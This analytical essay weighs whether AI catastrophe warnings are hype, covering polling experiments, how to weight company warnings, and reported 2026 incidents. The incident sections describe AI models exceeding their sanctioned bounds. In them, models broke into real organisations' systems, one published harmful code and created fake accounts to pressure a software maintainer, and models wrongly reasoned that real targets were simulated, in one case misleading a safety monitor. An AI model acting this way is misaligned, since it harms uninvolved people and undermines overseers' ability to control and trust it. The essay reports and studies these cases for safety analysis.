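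This is a fair warning against explaining too much with a metaphor. A pattern observed in one test may not appear in another, and a model with one aim will not necessarily form others. But a chess program is also a fixed function with no feelings about winning, yet it finds ways to protect its king that its programmer never thought of, because they follow from the position and the rules for choosing moves. Researchers don't have to decide whether a language model's aims are real goals to test whether it pursues them with similar persistence over long tasks.

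Some of the industry's harshest critics think their allies overuse the word "hype". In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer mention a jobs crisis and AI tools that led to people losing their visas because of what they had said. They think calling everything a con, a bubble or an advertisement is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. Without defending forecasts of superintelligence, they argue that a system need not be superhuman to do a great deal of political damage, and that critics who concentrate on exaggerated claims may overlook what it can already do.

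If AI lacks the power claimed for it, the exaggeration can itself cause harm. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. People unfamiliar with the technology are then more likely to accept its wrong answers. A hospital that believes a chatbot is close to superhuman may see less need for a doctor to check its advice.

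### Do warnings distract from present harms?

The fourth premise is the most political and the only one researchers have tested with a large experiment. Mitchell's complaint about ignoring active harms and Nature's editorial both depend on it. Marcus made the same complaint in 2026, writing that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, called this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked participants how much various risks concerned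 them. The researchers had registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

Participants who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms such as bias stayed high. This is evidence against the idea that attention to one danger reduces concern about another. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about human extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

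This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the premise, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. A person can worry about both, just as someone who reads about nuclear war does not stop caring about road accidents. The experiments also make it harder to argue that extinction warnings have captured the public imagination. But Hoes and Gilardi ran them before the panic of September 2026, and reading a few headlines is much less exposure than weeks of television coverage.

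Surveys can't show what people do with limited time and money. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four of them on extinction. Only six remain for everything else, even if every member is as worried about biased decisions as before. Newspapers have a similar problem with space, and so do foundations with grants. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement is mainly about the direction of public debate and regulation, which an experiment on individual opinions does not measure.

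Vinsel's 2024 complaint is also about scarce research effort. A sociologist who spends three years studying a technology that hardly anyone uses cannot spend those years studying a warehouse where software already sets the pace of work. The sociologist may still care as much about warehouse workers, and a survey measuring that concern would show no change.

Some evidence suggests that attention to the two kinds of harm can grow together. Fortune (2026) contrasts the response to Coxon with the response to Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 with a similar message. Data centres were not a political issue then, and there was no meaningful public backlash against AI. By September 2026 there was a backlash, and politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz responded to Coxon. If that explanation is right, anger about harms people could already see helped an extinction warning to spread.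 But this is one magazine's reading of events that had several causes, and it doesn't show whether the warning then drew attention away from the original complaints. Researchers would have to count hearings, grants and news reports on each kind of harm before and after September 2026 to find out.

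## How much weight to give warnings from AI companies

Anthropic's employees stand to gain if investors think its models are extraordinarily powerful. That is a good reason to give their warnings less weight, but it does not show that the warnings are false.

How far a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. In odds, the rule is

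odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model is dangerous. A disinterested expert would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not, so hearing the alarm should raise the listener's estimate to 47%. A company that profits from alarm might raise it 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to 14%. If the company were equally likely to warn either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. The estimate should fall only if the company is more likely to warn about harmless models than dangerous ones, a claim that people who allege criti-hype seldom make.

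The same rule gives extra weight to statements that may harm the speaker. A company has little reason to invent a failure that could bring lawsuits or drive away customers.

Listeners can also look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. Anyone with enough computing power can check a published proof, and outside testers can try a model. Warnings from people who have no stake in a company, or who gave one up, are more likely to be sincere, but sincere people can still lack knowledge. Giving up his shares did not make Jacob Coxon any better at predicting what AI will do in 2030, and people who never had a stake often cannot see the most advanced models.

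### A Spanish briefing on science and marketing

Ten days after Coxon's resignation, Spain's Science Media Centre held a briefing where three prominent Spanish AI researchers discussed whether such warnings were science or marketing (SMC Spain, *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative*, 2026). Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the AI institute of Spain's national research council, saw the warnings as marketing, a distraction and an attempt to shirk responsibility. He argued that describing models in human terms makes them seem more autonomous and powerful than they are, which helps to sell them. He thought slowing down would not be enough and wanted developers to turn to specialised systems that people can understand and control more easily.

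Senén Barro, who directs a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said there was currently "no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk". But he was worried about cybersecurity and the lack of regulation, and compared AI companies to carmakers who improve only the engine while nobody looks after the roads or trains the drivers.

Barro also said that academic research had fallen behind the companies for lack of investment, and that their secrecy made it hard to know what was happening. This somewhat weakens his first remark, because if independent scientists cannot properly examine the leading systems, their failure to find a basis for alarm is not strong evidence that there is none. It is still reasonable to expect the people predicting a catastrophe to supply the evidence, which the companies are withholding.

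Nuria Oliver, director of the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, thought the tools were already dangerous. Aside from the deliberate use of AI for cyberattacks, she was most concerned that models can carry out such attacks when nobody expects it. Her claim is about the present, so people can check it against events, including several from that summer.

### Anthropic's account of its own failures

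On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its fuller account in September added a fourth incident. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as is usual in such tests.

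In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but because the company had the same name as the fictional target, the model assumed the exercise permitted the attack.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from points partway through the incident. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of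 the model the same computer outputs without the preceding events, and those copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue. The company admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them.

This revision deserves more trust than the original explanation because it moves the blame from a faulty connection to the product. Anthropic also disclosed that its pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. A sceptic can reply that a model able to break into real companies sounds formidable, and that the account also promotes Anthropic's policy of pacing AI development.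 Those are fair reasons to treat the policy with caution, but they do not change what happened to the affected organisations.

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's account. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can compare the model's reasoning with the evidence it had. The company also says it notified everyone affected, and those people could dispute what it says. Nobody outside the company can confirm that there were only four serious incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained the fourth. A second search began with 481 million and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that seemed most relevant. It found nothing else as serious, but an automated reviewer can be fooled, as the monitor was. METR has agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to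 employees.

The incidents are mixed evidence about the risk of catastrophe. They show that current models can break into real systems and that some will continue despite signs that they should stop. But each model was working alone on an attack it had been told to carry out. Anthropic found no hidden goals, coordination or attempts to conceal anything, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulation of part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case, so it is uncertain how they would behave on the real internet.

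### The same model in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not sell AI models, so the commercial argument against company warnings does not apply to its warnings. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in a routine security test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

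AISI reviewed 122 attempts at the same challenge by several models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of these attempts, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such attempts among the 43 that Mythos 5 made.

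AISI accepted that it had partly enabled the behaviour by deliberately allowing internet access and turning off safeguards. But that does not seem to be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its attempts. If its 43 attempts were among the 122, the other models did so only once in 79. The difference could reflect greater willingness to cross a boundary, or just greater skill at finding a way across.

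AISI researchers then recreated the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but they saw similar results in models from other companies.

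A developer can excuse bad behaviour in a safety test by pointing out that the model had written that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat the behaviour as important evidence anyway. Their advice seems sound, since a model whose reasoning can lead it to conclude that a real person is simulated may reach the same conclusion outside a test. Still, harmful acts in a simulation would not necessarily all happen in the real world.

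Outsiders would need access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards to repeat the experiments, and few people have it. But two organisations with different interests examined the same events and published on the same day, and they agree on the main facts. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. Better training would reduce the danger, but recognising tests would only make it harder to detect.

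The British case is evidence that models can act against people nobody meant to involve, and it is stronger evidence than a company's warning. Like Anthropic's incidents, it provides little evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to complete a security exercise, and one software maintainer stopped the most serious attempt by rejecting the code.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

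Progress inside an AI laboratory may not be visible to outsiders for months, whereas a break-in leaves traces on other people's computers. METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined the company's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

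Their public evidence is mainly an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The table compares the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
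| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence the public cannot see | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained in one year about what they would previously have gained in two. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

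METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. On the simplest reading, if the overall rate had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Other causes were probably more important in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and that METR's team was not unanimous about the overall conclusion.

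Staff impressions would have given a far more dramatic result. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer may write an experiment in a tenth of the time but still wait a week for it to run, and the experiment may fail.

#### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and used it to withhold most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR said the company's reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

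That reason is convenient for Anthropic, since the same details would help its competitors, but it may also be correct. If AI is dangerous because companies are developing it too quickly, publishing details that help them go faster would increase the danger. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to know exactly how much.

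Readers can compare the scores of released models, but those scores do not settle the question. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the Mythos models were a single jump and that the pace had not lastingly changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The single-jump argument fails once the unreleased models are included, so outsiders lack the data that matter most. METR did not try the unreleased models itself either, and relied on records and interviews.

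The public must therefore trust METR, which has interests of its own. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months to study the risks of AI, and it would have less work if nobody thought AI was risky. It also depends on companies for access, and has said that criticising redactions might affect whether it gets access again. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

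METR's record is reassuring because it has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and badly framed. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so their finding did not simply confirm their expectations.

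The assessment also complicates the idea that Anthropic exaggerates its power whenever it can. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the confidential version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A company trying to impress investors would presumably have rounded up, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which gave it a reason to round down. Motives could explain either choice, so only the numbers can show which statement was accurate.

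METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so this forecast carries more weight than one made in an interview or on social media, but it could still be wrong.

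METR's finding is about the pace of research and does not show that faster progress will end in disaster. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The work also covered tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, nevertheless points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, governments have less time to prepare than past trends implied, because AI would make what used to be four years of progress in the two years it can take to write a safety rule.

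### How much proof should a law require?

Researchers can document harm that an AI system has already caused with a kind of evidence that nobody has for a prediction. If a court uses software to predict who will re-offend, researchers can count the people the software wrongly labelled dangerous and compare the rates for Black and white defendants. They may still argue about the cause or the remedy, but they have real cases and a comparison group. Ethics researchers are right that governments can act on such findings without first settling what AI will do in ten years.

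Because a predicted catastrophe has not happened, researchers can only study the steps that might lead to it. It would require a model with the ability to do great harm, a tendency to do it or a person who wanted it done, an opportunity, and a failure of safeguards. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Moderate disagreements about each step produce large disagreements about the result, which helps explain why estimates of extinction risk vary so widely. The 2026 incidents are evidence about ability, tendency and safeguards on a small scale, but they do not show how likely the same failures are to combine into something irreversible.

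The absence of a past catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. After 1,000 independent trials without an accident, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the risk per trial is below about 0.3%. A clean record with one generation of models may not apply to a more capable generation.

Governments therefore face the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which they risk either acting too early or waiting too long. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about waiting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. Casper and his colleagues also point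 to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

The tobacco industry's history shows that companies can profit from doubt as well as from alarm, but it does not prove that doubt about AI is equally unfounded. By the 1960s scientists could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and nobody can make such a comparison for a disaster that has not happened.

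Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. The group includes Sanmi Koyejo, one of the three researchers behind the mirage argument, and Arvind Narayanan, who had questioned GPT-4's exam scores. They want scientific understanding, not hype, to guide policy, and they also want policy to produce evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, protecting outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitoring harm once a product is in use.

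Casper and colleagues reach much the same practical conclusion. They argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study risks, and they list 15 ways to do so. The main difference is that Bommasani's group worries about rules built on hype, while Casper's worries that demands for proof will become an excuse to do nothing.

A sensible standard of evidence would depend on how burdensome a rule is and how easily a government can reverse it. Requiring a company to report that its model has broken into someone else's computer is a small burden, and the events of 2026 are more than enough to justify it. The public learned of Anthropic's incidents because Anthropic chose to publish them. A long ban on training more powerful models could be a much larger burden, so its supporters need stronger evidence that the later steps towards catastrophe are likely, though it would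 be unfair to require that a catastrophe happen first.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Legislators could start by examining the withheld part of METR's assessment in private, with experts who work for neither Anthropic nor METR. They could then report whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion, without telling competitors how to speed up.
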